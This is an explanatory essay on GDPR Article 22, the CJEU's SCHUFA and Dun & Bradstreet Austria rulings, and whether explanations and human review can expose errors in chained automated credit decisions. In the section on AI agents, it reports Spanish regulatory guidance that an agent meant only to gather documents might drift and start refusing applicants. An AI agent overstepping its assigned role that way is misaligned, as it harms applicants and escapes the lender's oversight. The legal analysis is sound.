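# Can human reviewers catch errors in long automated decision chains? Explanation rights and the evidence

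## Automated decision chains and the rights that apply to them

Banks, employers and public authorities use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit payment. Often the software works as a decision chain, a sequence of automated steps in which each step uses the output of earlier ones and the last produces an outcome for a person. One organisation may run the whole chain, or several may run parts of it.

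In the European Union, people who face such decisions have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The data subject is the person whose personal data an organisation processes and about whom it decides. The controller is the organisation that determines why and how to process those data, and so has the legal duties. Broadly, the data subject can ask the controller how its automated decisions work, and can often ask for a human to review the result.

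### A loan application in five steps

Take a hypothetical applicant who asks an online lender for €15,000. Her payslip shows take-home pay of €3,150 a month.

| Step | What the software does | Result for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Matching | Finds her record in a credit agency's files by name, birth date and address | The right record |
| 2. Reading documents | Extracts the pay figure from her payslip | €1,350 instead of €3,150 |
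| 3. Estimating income | Works out a regular monthly income from the extracted figure | €1,350 |
| 4. Scoring | Combines income, debts and payment history into one number | 560 |
| 5. Cut-off | Compares the score with the lender's minimum of 600 | Refusal |

Suppose she would have scored 640 and received the loan with the right pay figure. A step is one operation in the chain, with an input and an output. Four of the five steps here worked correctly. The income estimate was right for pay of €1,350, the score was right for that income, and her score of 560 was below the required 600. The misread payslip is an upstream error, which is a mistake at an early step that later steps carry forward by working correctly on the wrong input.

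Anyone who wants to find the mistake needs a record of what happened between the payslip and the refusal. A trace is a record of a system's steps, actions and stated reasons that a reviewer can read. For this loan, the trace might be a dozen lines long, with the matched record's identifier, the extracted figures, the income estimate, the score and the cut-off. A lender could also give the file to an AI agent. This is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. With an agent, the steps may differ between applicants, and the trace may be much longer.

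Real chains of this sort have reached the courts. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She said some of that information was incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

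### What the GDPR provides

Article 22(1) gives a person the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. A decision is solely automated if the controller reaches it without human involvement that could change the result. Recital 71, a paragraph of the regulation's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one of two examples, so the loan chain is a standard case as long as nobody at the lender intervenes. However, Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a law-firm commentary, reports the prevailing view that refusing a contract does not change a person's legal position. On that view, a loan refusal comes under Article 22 only if it affects the applicant in a similarly significant way.

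The provision is framed as an individual right, but Thomas Helbing reads it as a prohibition that binds the controller whether or not anyone invokes it, because otherwise companies could count on people not knowing about the right. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, is consistent with this reading, since it treats such processing as lawful only under an exception.

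Article 22(2) contains three exceptions. A controller may make a purely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An online lender would normally rely on the contract or on consent, and in those two cases Article 22(3) requires the lender to provide safeguards. These must at least allow the applicant to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must itself set out suitable safeguards.

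Articles 13, 14 and 15 set out the duties to inform. Article 13 covers data that the controller collects from the person herself, such as the payslip, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as the credit agency's record. Under both, the controller must tell her about the processing without being asked. Article 15 lets her request the information herself, including after the refusal. All three require the controller to disclose the existence of automated decision-making covered by Article 22, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and expected consequences of the processing for her.

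The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but in none of these articles. The recital's list of safeguards is nearly the same as the one in Article 22(3), but it adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals guide the interpretation of a regulation but are not binding by themselves.

The wording of Article 22 could still change. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. In a position paper, the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026) objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop that change. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and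 the summary in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) does not list Article 22 among the amendments. Talks with the European Parliament will start only once Parliament has settled its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), so the original text applies for now.

### Why scholars disputed a right to explanation

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation, and newspapers repeated the claim. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in their 2017 paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, arguing that people would get only a limited "right to be informed".

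Their argument depends on the difference between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a specific decision. The lender can tell every applicant in advance that it considers income, debts and payment history, and that a low score leads to refusal. Only after the decision can it tell this applicant that it put her income at €1,350 and how heavily that counted. The difference matters for finding errors because the general description would be the same if the software had read her payslip correctly.

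Wachter and colleagues found no binding duty to explain a specific decision. Article 22(3) doesn't include one, and they thought the omission was deliberate because the European Parliament's draft had put a right to an explanation in the article itself, and the negotiators left it only in the recital. Notices under Articles 13 and 14 come before any decision exists, so they can describe only the system. Article 15 was harder for them to rule out because a person can use it after a decision. They relied on its wording, which matches the earlier articles and refers to "envisaged" consequences, and on how member states had applied the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, mostly limiting the duty to a general account. They conceded that the wording of Article 15 could not settle the matter alone, and that courts might one day read a right to an explanation into the "suitable measures" of Article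 22(3).

Later the same year, Selbst and Powles argued in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* that Articles 13 to 15 already create the right, whatever it is called. The information has to be meaningful to the data subject, who presumably has no technical training. They proposed to test this by what she can do with the information. For instance, she should learn enough to contest the decision or judge whether she has a discrimination claim. They thought a rigid line between explaining the system and explaining the decision missed the point.

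The two sides disagreed more about where to begin than about the wording. One began with what the drafters had left out of Article 22, and the other with what the information is for. The EU Court of Justice moved towards the second reading in its 2025 judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The dispute matters less for consumer loans because of a newer law, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023. According to the European Parliament's summary, consumers should have the right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. Under Article 18(8), in the copy hosted by LawPlayer, that intervention includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The directive's condition is broader than the GDPR's because the processing need not be solely automated.

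### Two jobs of human review

Human review enters this law at two points, and the difference has large consequences for the applicant.

Review before the decision means that a person examines the automated output before it takes effect. If an employee of the lender studies the file, has the power to depart from the score and uses her own judgement, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. The applicant then has no claim to human intervention under Article 22(3) either because, as Thomas Helbing explains, the review has already taken place. A lender therefore has an incentive to place someone between the score and the refusal. If that person's review is weak, the error gets through and the applicant also loses a safeguard against it. Merely confirming the score does not count as review. Draft guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, which Selbst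 and Powles quote, required oversight to be more than "a token gesture".

Review on request happens after a solely automated decision, when the data subject contests it. An exception makes the decision lawful, and this review is one of the exception's conditions. The reviewer must be able to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds, according to PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*. This guidance comes from a European research project and draws on the same authorities' guidelines. The applicant has no right to a different answer, so a reviewer who looks at the merits may still confirm the refusal.

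A reviewer who acts on request has a far easier task than an employee who checks files before the decision. The employee may see hundreds of files, most perhaps without any fault, and nobody has told her where to look. The reviewer sees only contested cases and may have a letter that points to the disputed fact, such as "my pay is €3,150". But this review begins only if the applicant suspects a mistake, so people who accept a wrong refusal as deserved never receive it.

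### Three kinds of error

Either reviewer might find wrong data, meaning an input that does not match the facts. The credit agency's file might contain a debt that the applicant repaid years ago, or the matching step might attach the record of a stranger with the same name and birth date. Article 5 of the GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate. Comparing the input with its source reveals such an error, and the applicant is often best placed to do this.

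Wrong processing means that a step mishandles its input. For example, software that estimates monthly income might divide yearly pay by fourteen when the employer pays in twelve instalments. To spot this, a reviewer has to know what the step should have done, which an applicant rarely knows. Recital 71 is relevant to this kind of error too, since under it controllers should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors.

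In a chain, the same error can be both wrong processing and wrong data. The misread payslip is wrong processing at the reading step and wrong data at every step after it. A reviewer who examines only the scoring step would find the calculation correct, even though the income it uses is false, and could honestly report that the scoring software works.

A wrong result can also come from correct processing of correct data. As the CJEU described SCHUFA's method, scoring assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as its members have. Suppose 20 of every 100 people in the applicant's group fail to repay. A lender that refuses the whole group turns away 80 people who would have repaid, and the record of each refusal shows no processing fault. To spot one of the 80, a reviewer needs a fact that the chain never received, such as a signed contract for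 a better-paid job. Such a fact is most likely to reach the reviewer through the applicant's right to express her point of view. "Error" may not be the right word here, since the lender may have accepted those refusals in order to avoid 20 bad loans. No one can check afterwards whether a particular refusal was wrong, because a person who never received the loan cannot show that she would have repaid it.

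### The assumption behind the rights

The duties to inform and the rights to review rest on the same assumption that a person who receives an explanation of an automated decision can find any error in it. Selbst and Powles's test depends on a similar assumption, since information that enables a person to contest a decision must help her see what to contest. PANELFIT likewise expects explanations to help people decide which rights to use, and warns that people who are told too little may demand human intervention unnecessarily.

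Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, points out that the usual explanation methods only approximate what a complex model did. He believes these explanations may mislead people or inspire unearned trust, and are too unreliable a basis for overturning unfair decisions. His article is an opinion piece and does not measure how people perform with such explanations.

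The loan example raises a separate difficulty, which would remain even if every explanation were faithful. "Refused mainly because of a monthly income of €1,350" accurately describes what the chain did, but the income figure is wrong. The applicant knows her pay and would see the mistake at once. An employee of the lender would find the same figure in the income estimate and in the inputs to the score, and would discover the error only by opening the payslip.

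## Which step in a chain counts as the decision

Article 22 gives rights to people who face a "decision". The loan chain produces five outputs, from the matched record to the refusal. If only the refusal is a decision, only the lender has to explain the logic and offer human review. If the score is also a decision, whoever computed it has the same duties. The distinction matters a great deal when different organisations run the steps, as in the SCHUFA case, but hardly matters when one lender runs them all, because that lender is responsible for every step.

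### The score as a decision in SCHUFA

OQ, whose loan application had failed, wanted SCHUFA to disclose her data and delete the entries she disputed. *To Score Is to Decide*, Nathan Genicot's 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, gives her score as 85.96%. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether computing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

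In paragraph 43 of its judgment, the CJEU held that Article 22(1) applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure", and the CJEU concluded that the term is broad enough to cover calculating someone's creditworthiness.

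The remaining question was the effect on the applicant, which was less obvious because SCHUFA itself does not refuse anyone a loan. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding of fact that banks refuse a consumer with an insufficient score "in almost all cases". It therefore held in paragraph 50 that where a score "plays a determining role" in the granting of credit, establishing the score is itself a decision under Article 22(1). Genicot finds the order of this reasoning curious because the court considered whether the score determines what happens to the consumer when it examined effects, not when it examined the meaning of "decision". In practice, the test depends mostly on how closely the organisation receiving the score follows it.

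The CJEU supported this reading in paragraphs 61 to 63 by considering what would happen without it. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, the applicant could not require SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank might owe her that explanation, but it generally could not give one because it receives the score without the calculation behind it. The CJEU saw this as a gap in legal protection and a way around Article 22.

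The CJEU confirmed that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, so SCHUFA's scoring is unlawful unless an exception covers it. The Wiesbaden court looked for an exception in a German provision on credit scores, but had serious doubts about it because the provision regulates only the use of scores, not their production. This all concerns the original wording of Article 22, which remains in force while the EU institutions negotiate the Digital Omnibus.

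### From two links to ten

Under the judgment, if an agency computes a score and a lender almost always follows it, the score in this two-step chain is a decision and the agency owes the duties. The CJEU did not make this depend on whether a bank employee signs the refusal. It left open whether the refusal is a second decision, so one rejected application may contain two decisions by two controllers.

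Suppose a credit agency carries out the first four steps of the loan chain, and the lender only compares the score with its minimum of 600 and refuses everyone below it. The agency's score of 560 then plays a determining role. The judgment helps the applicant here because it lets her question the agency, which holds the payslip and the wrong pay figure, while the lender has only the score.

If a separate company read the payslips and sold the extracted figures to the agency, whether its figure of €1,350 was also a decision would depend on how one measures influence. The figure was decisive for this applicant, who would have scored 640 with the correct one. But the CJEU looked at what usually follows a low score across many applications. A pay figure of €1,350 does not usually lead to refusal in the same way, because someone with equally low pay but no debts and a perfect payment history might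 still reach 600. By that measure, the reading step has no determining role, even though the error occurred there. A court looking for the most influential step therefore has no reason to expect the error to be in that step.

Each measure has a problem in longer chains. Asking what would have changed this applicant's result includes too much, since a smaller debt might also have lifted her above 600, which would make the debt record a decision too. Asking what usually determines results may include nothing before the last step. Suppose ten companies each supply one rating and the lender adds them up. The applicant's total is 560, and raising any single rating to its best value would add at most 10 points, so at least four ratings would have to change for her to reach 600. The ten ratings together determine the outcome, but none would count as a decision because no single one determines it.

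If the lender's software then refuses her without human involvement, the refusal is still a solely automated decision and she can contest it. But the lender may not know how the ten companies produced their ratings, which is again the problem from paragraph 63. If an employee with real discretion takes the last step instead, the refusal is not solely automated either, and the chain may contain no Article 22 decision. A court could avoid this result by treating the ten ratings as one process. The CJEU's concern about gaps in protection would support that, but paragraph 50 would not be enough, since it concerns one value from one agency.

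### Applicants who never reach a person

Two years before the judgment, Binns and Veale examined what they call multi-stage profiling, in which several automated or manual stages together affect a person. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), they used simplified examples modelled on real systems to describe five complications for Article 22. One is where to locate the decision. Another is that a process may have adequate human input in general and still handle some people entirely by machine.

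This can happen in the loan chain if the lender replaces its single cut-off with three bands. In the following example, which uses invented figures, the software has misread 20 payslips among 1,000 applications, each time understating the applicant's pay.

| Score | What happens | Applications | Misread payslips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 | Automatic refusal | 300 | 15 |
| 500 to 699 | An employee decides | 200 | 5 |
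| 700 or more | Automatic approval | 500 | 0 |

An employee now considers the applicant with 560 points. The lender can truthfully say that its staff decide the difficult cases, but software alone refused the 300 people with the lowest scores. Because Article 22 is about the individual data subject, it is most naturally read as protecting those 300 regardless of how the lender decides the other cases. A regulator that looks only at the process as a whole could miss them.

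The bands also limit what human review can achieve. An employee who opens every payslip in the files she sees and spots every mistake will find only 5 of the 20. Her detection rate, the share of wrong outputs she identifies as wrong, is 100% for those files and 25% for all the lender's errors. The most serious misreadings are the least likely to reach her because they lower the score the most, so she might conclude that the software rarely makes large mistakes.

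Binns and Veale add that earlier automation can rule out some results even for people whose files reach a human. If the software has already capped the permitted loans at €5,000, the employee cannot approve €15,000, whatever her own judgement. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, gives the example of software that estimates how much a person is willing to pay. Such estimates may inform human decisions about insurance, housing, credit and recruitment. She thought they escaped Article 22 because a human made the final decision, though since SCHUFA that would depend on whether the estimate plays a determining role. Of the five complications, she considers the law's focus on the last step perhaps the most significant, because earlier steps shape the choices of the person who takes it.

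Article 22 requires a significant effect, but it is unclear whether the effect must actually occur or only be possible. If only actual effects count, the lender cannot tell which applicants Article 22 covers until it has scored them, yet it has to inform them when it collects their data. If possible effects count, the 500 people with automatic approvals have the same rights as the 300 with refusals. That would be simpler to administer, and few of the 500 would want a review.

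Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could derive clear, fair and consistent rules for many realistic settings. The CJEU has since set a fairly clear rule for one common arrangement in SCHUFA, but that case did not involve sorting applicants into bands, so the court did not need to decide how much human attention each band must receive.

### Adding up small effects

Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, argues for a "cumulative" doctrine that assesses the steps in a chain together. Under this doctrine, a series of automated steps can trigger Article 22 if their combined effect is significant, such as an effect on a person's livelihood, credit or access to public services, even when each step looks minor. He supports this with decisions by courts and data protection authorities in several countries.

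Mike's clearest examples come from platform work. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court considered automated decisions about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. It found no breach of Article 22 in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which were reversible, or in the allocation of rides, whose economic effects were short-term. It did apply Article 22 to the fines that Ola's software imposed for poor performance. Mike reads this as recognition that small fines can add up to a large effect. The Italian data protection authority reached a similar result for the food delivery company Deliveroo, whose software ranked riders and so determined who could work the busiest hours. The ranking affected what riders earned, even though no single shift was decisive.

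Mike discusses a public-sector system that the Austrian employment service used to sort jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work. Counsellors directed intensive help to the middle group and gave less to people with poor prospects. This resembles the two-link chain in SCHUFA, since a machine classified jobseekers and a human then allocated support. The Austrian data protection authority found the processing unlawful, but the Federal Administrative Court overturned that finding because a statute provided a public-interest justification. Mike follows the case only as far as that appeal. The case only weakly supports his doctrine because the classification by itself affected access to support.

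Most of these cases concern repeated outcomes that a worker could notice, such as the fines Ola's drivers received or the shifts Deliveroo's riders were offered or denied. The loan applicant receives one outcome, produced by many steps that she never sees. A court can add up repeated fines by measuring their total effect on a driver, but to add up processing steps it has to decide how far back in the chain the decision began, and perhaps which of several companies made it. The platform cases offer little help with that. The CJEU's concern about circumvention offers more support, and Mike also invokes it when he argues that regulators should look at substance if a controller divides a decision into minor steps.

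Mike decides which effects count by distinguishing a single missed opportunity from a lasting assessment. A driver who does not get a particular ride keeps the same standing on the platform, but if the software flags or downgrades him, he may get fewer rides from then on. Mike would apply Article 22 to the downgrade but not to the missed ride. A credit score is like the downgrade because it is a judgement about a person and can affect later applications. The distinction is less helpful when missed opportunities are repeated. Mike thinks recruitment software can significantly affect people if it systematically keeps certain groups of applicants from reaching a human reviewer, even though no single rejection seems important.

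An early step can count as the decision on its own if it ends the process. In 2019 the Finnish Data Protection Ombudsman applied Article 22 to the lender Svea Ekonomi, which automatically excluded credit applicants on the basis of an age limit. A simple rule like this might come first in a chain, but the applicants it excluded never reached a later step.

The national decisions in Mike's survey date from 2019 to 2023, and he does not show any of them applying the CJEU's "draws strongly" test, so they are poor evidence of how courts have used the judgment. His own standard is also looser than the CJEU's. It includes an intermediate output that "materially" shapes a later result, and many outputs do that without playing a determining role. The payslip reader's figure would probably meet Mike's standard but probably not the CJEU's.

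### When an AI agent runs the chain

An AI agent makes the steps harder to list in advance. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* (2026), a law-firm summary, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to reschedule every client meeting affected by a new travel policy. The agent may open calendars, search several systems and send messages without a human deciding on any individual step.

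Freshfields was writing about *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the AEPD, the Spanish data protection authority. The AEPD says that using an agent does not always involve a decision under Article 22. For instance, an agent that finds events online and sends employees summaries matched to their declared interests makes no such decision. Under the guidance, a decision counts only if it can significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact on them, or, in the most extreme cases, exclude or discriminate against them.

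This test easily separates a loan refusal from an event summary, but it does not identify which step in a chain is the decision. Freshfields reads the guidance as a warning to assess actions that affect people indirectly or through "downstream processes". The AEPD's section on Article 22 contains no rule for when an intermediate action becomes a decision. An agent's search of a credit file affects nobody by itself, but it may affect the applicant a great deal if the agent picks the wrong file.

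The SCHUFA test is also difficult to apply here. SCHUFA produced the same kind of score for every consumer, so the Wiesbaden court could find that low scores almost always led to refusal. A lending agent may check a second credit file for one applicant, request another payslip from the next and do neither for a third. The step that settles the result can then differ from person to person, and there may be too few comparable cases to establish what "almost always" follows from it. The AEPD also warns that an agent's reasoning can drift from its purpose, and that this can result in automated decisions that breach Article 22. A lender might therefore intend an agent only to gather documents and later discover that it had been turning applicants away.

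The AEPD is more definite about who is responsible. A company that provides the whole agent as a service will normally be a processor, which handles personal data on the controller's behalf. So will an outside service to which the agent sends personal data as part of the same processing. When the agent obtains personal data from another organisation's records, that organisation and the one using the agent are generally separate controllers. For the loan, this suggests that a hired payslip reader would be the lender's processor and the credit agency a separate controller. The lender could not avoid responsibility for the misread payslip by blaming its supplier. The AEPD expects controllers to document the data flows and identify each third party and its role, which would also help an applicant complain to the right company.

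The guidance includes a security rule that could change whether Article 22 applies. Under the "rule of 2", an agent should do at most two of three things: process uncontrolled input, have access to sensitive information and act automatically. A lending agent that reads uploaded payslips, consults credit files and sends refusals does all three. The lender could comply by having a person supervise the refusals. If that person has real influence over the result, the review takes place before the decision, and the applicant loses her right to a review on request. A measure against manipulated documents would then have reduced her rights under data protection law. She may still be better off if the supervisor also catches misread payslips, but otherwise she is worse off.

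### Whether every score becomes a decision

The SCHUFA judgment covers scores on which someone else relies heavily. Some regulators and commentators concluded that it would affect all providers of automated decision-making and predictive AI. Boardman and Lölfing, two lawyers at Bird & Bird, call this an overstatement in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. They argue that producing a score falls outside Article 22 if lenders give significant weight to other factors. They also question the facts behind the ruling, since in their experience credit agencies usually tell lenders by contract not to decide on the score alone.

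They are right that the words "determining role" set a limit. Their point about contracts is weaker, because a contract records what a lender has promised to do, while the CJEU relied on a finding about what banks actually did. An agency whose customers refuse nearly everyone with a low score should not escape Article 22 because its standard terms recommend something else.

The objection is stronger because every score that counts as a decision needs an exception. Genicot notes that credit agencies have no contract with the consumers they score, and Boardman and Lölfing doubt that consent would be valid, because a person who withheld it would probably suffer for it. They think an agency might argue that the score is necessary for the contract between lender and borrower. Otherwise the agency depends on legislation. If every minor rating in a chain of ten were a decision, ten companies would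 face the same difficulty, including some whose ratings almost never change a result.

But the narrower reading has its own practical defect, because it makes the status of a score depend on what the lender does with it. An agency might send the same score of 560 to two lenders, one that refuses everyone below 600 and another that treats the score as one factor among many. On the CJEU's test, the score is a decision only in the first case, although the agency did the same thing in both. Genicot points out that the agency must know which information duties apply before it processes the data, yet often cannot foresee how others will use the score. He suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. As a possible model, he mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, along with the key factors that lowered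 them, no matter how anyone later uses the scores.

The American rule does not quite support his suggestion, because it requires disclosure without prohibiting the score. Separating disclosure from prohibition would answer much of the objection, since an agency could be required to explain every score without needing an exception for each. The GDPR may already allow something similar. Article 15 requires meaningful information about the logic "at least" for decisions under Article 22, and Mike reports that national courts disagree about whether the duty extends to other processing.

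When Article 22 does not apply, the rest of the GDPR still does. In January 2021 the AEPD found that employees of the Spanish bank Caixabank used independent judgement when they made credit decisions from automated profiles, so Article 22 did not apply. According to Mike, the AEPD still fined the bank €6 million because it had not properly informed people about the profiles and had relied on invalid consent. The loan applicant also has a right to a copy of her personal data from any controller that holds them, whether or not that controller made a decision. Those data include the misread pay figure, but she would have to know which company to ask.

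## Whether explaining every step satisfies the law

Even if the loan applicant asks the right company, she needs an answer she can use. The company could give her a step-level explanation, which covers what each step did and why, from the matched record to the comparison with 600. It could also give her an outcome-level explanation, which covers which facts about her led to the refusal and what would have changed it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment on what people can demand under Article 15 of the GDPR, the Court of Justice held that a detailed description of every step is not enough on its own.

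### A good score and a refused contract

A woman known in the judgment as CK wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract in Austria. The operator refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company then called Bisnode, had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy enough. As in SCHUFA, one business produced the assessment and another acted on it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had. It had sent her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight in it. In October 2019 the court found that this did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.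 The ruling became final, but CK received no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already done enough, so she had to sue in the Administrative Court of Vienna.

The Vienna court saw clear indications that the company had told CK something untrue, a more serious problem than missing detail. The information sent to her, including the score, showed very good credit standing (paragraph 27 of the judgment), but the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Court of Justice left it to the Vienna court to establish the facts.

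"We gave these data equal weight" is a short explanation anyone can understand, but it apparently did not describe the assessment that led to CK being refused a contract. She had reason to doubt it because a very good score did not fit a refusal. If the company had sent her a mediocre score from the same unrelated calculation, she would probably have believed it.

### The expert's list

The Vienna court appointed an expert to help it decide exactly what the company must disclose. Paragraph 24 lists the four items the expert considered the minimum. The table applies them to the loan example, with invented points for the scoring step.

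| Item on the expert's list | What the loan applicant would receive |
|---|---|
| The personal data used to form each factor | Monthly pay of €1,350, her debts and her payment history |
| The mathematical formula | Score = income points + debt points + history points |
| The value she received for each factor | 120 + 180 + 260 = 560 |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | For income: below €1,500, 120 points; €1,500 to €2,499, 160 points; €2,500 or more, 200 points |

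With this list, the applicant could redo the calculation and work out that her real pay of €3,150 would have given her 200 income points and a score of 640.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check whether the company had told her the truth. Under paragraph 25, the company would have to add a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all produced with the same calculation rule. Richard de la Tour (2024), who advised the court as Advocate General, reported a more detailed version of this demand in his non-binding opinion on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It called for at least 25 comparable cases that had not been anonymised. The comparison cases matter because a company can disclose one formula and use another. If the disclosed formula also produces the scores of 25 other people, it is probably the one in use.

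According to the expert, CK could understand her profile and contest the decision only if she had the formula and knew how it valued each factor. That requirement is too strong for the loan applicant's error, because she needs only the pay figure in the first item. The formula would only confirm that 120, 180 and 260 add up to 560. It mattered more for CK because it was unclear which calculation the company had actually performed.

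### The procedure "actually applied"

The judges began by comparing the wording of Article 15 in different languages. The word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese and to "important" in Spanish and Polish, and the judges treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech text has a word for procedure and the Polish text has a word for principles. The judges combined the two in their definition of what the controller must explain.

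The Court of Justice then considered the purpose of the information, which is mainly to let people express their point of view and contest an automated decision. People cannot do this effectively if they do not understand the reasons for the decision. In paragraph 57 the Court therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result. The right comes from Article 15, as Selbst and Powles had argued.

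Under paragraphs 58 and 66, the controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using the person's data to obtain the result. The word "actually" matters in CK's case because the score the company sent her may not match its real profiling. If the Vienna court confirms this, the company must explain why the two differed and how it arrived at the real result.

This suggests that describing the usual procedure is not enough when a chain's steps vary. To explain what a lending agent did for one applicant, the lender would need a record of her case. The requirement is also a problem for the explanation methods that Douglas criticised, because they only approximate a complex model. The judges did not consider such methods, so it remains unclear how close an approximation must be.

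Article 12(1) also requires the explanation to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Under paragraph 59, the controller cannot comply merely by sending a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of all the steps, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This applies to much of the expert's list, at least if the company sends it without further explanation.

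A lender that described its five steps in plain language on one page might still comply, because the objection is to detail that people cannot follow. A trace with several hundred entries from an AI agent almost certainly would not comply. The lender also cannot claim that its chain is too complicated to summarise, since under paragraph 61 complexity does not remove the duty to explain. The judgment does not forbid adding technical detail. Richard de la Tour thought controllers could voluntarily disclose their algorithms if they also gave information that made the process and its outcome understandable.

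### Explaining what would have changed the result

The judgment's most practical suggestion, in paragraph 62, is that for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. The Court of Justice's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats the suggestion and adds that people must understand both which of their data the controller used and how.

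The loan applicant might then read: "With a monthly income of €1,500 or more, you would have received the loan." Moving up one income band would have added 40 points to her score, bringing it to exactly the required 600. She earns €3,150, so she would know at once that something was wrong, without needing to understand the scoring or even know that software had read her payslip. The sentence would be just as useful if the chain had fifty steps.

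But other sentences would be just as accurate. Suppose that debts below €5,000 would have earned her 220 debt points instead of 180, which would also have brought her to 600. The lender could then write, "With debts below €5,000, you would have received the loan." She does owe €8,000, so she might accept the refusal and spend a year paying off debt. The judges did not specify which variations a controller must mention. They did require that she be able to tell which of her data the lender used, so income should appear somewhere in the explanation, but perhaps without the figure.

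The applicant can obtain the figure through her separate right of access to her data. Under paragraph 63, people check whether their personal data are correct through that right rather than through the information about logic. If she asks only why the lender refused her, she may therefore learn less than if she also asks for a copy of her data.

The suggestion works least well when many inputs each have a small effect. In the earlier example of ten ratings that add up to 560, suppose every rating could have been exactly 10 points higher. Any four improvements would have been enough, and there are 210 ways to choose four ratings. A list of all 210 would not be concise. The lender could shorten it to "four of your ten ratings would have had to be 10 points higher", which is accurate and easy to read, but she still wouldn't know which rating to question.

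### What a data subject needs and what a reviewer needs

CK's case was about the explanation a data subject receives. The judges did not decide what an employee should examine when someone contests a decision, and their reasons for keeping the explanation short do not apply to that employee. A trained reviewer may need a formula that most applicants would not understand.

One sentence can be enough for the applicant because she knows her own circumstances. The reviewer usually doesn't, so he can't tell from the sentence about an income of €1,500 whether she earns that little or her payslip was misread.

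The next table shows what each of them could learn about four possible errors. In the third error, the software read her pay correctly, but a programmer had typed the limit of the lowest income band as €3,500 instead of €1,500.

| Error | What a short explanation could show the applicant | What a reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Misread payslip | An income that she knows is wrong | The original payslip |
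| Another person's debt in her file | A debt she does not recognise, if the lender mentions it | The agency's record and the details used to match it |
| Wrong limit for an income band | A required income of €3,500, which looks like the lender's policy | The limits the lender intended to use |
| One wrong rating among ten | A total that is too low | The data and method behind each rating |

A short explanation can therefore help an applicant check facts about herself, however long the chain is, if the explanation mentions the right fact. It does not let her or anyone else check the steps. In the example of the wrong income limit, "You would have received the loan with an income of €3,500" correctly describes the procedure actually applied, so the lender would have complied with the judgment and the error would remain hidden.

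Sending the reviewer an explanation of every step would not fully solve the problem either, since each explanation can be true even when the result is wrong. He also needs material from outside those explanations, such as the payslip or the intended income limits. The more steps and companies are involved, the more of this material he needs. A lender that designed its records only to produce short letters for applicants might not have kept this material.

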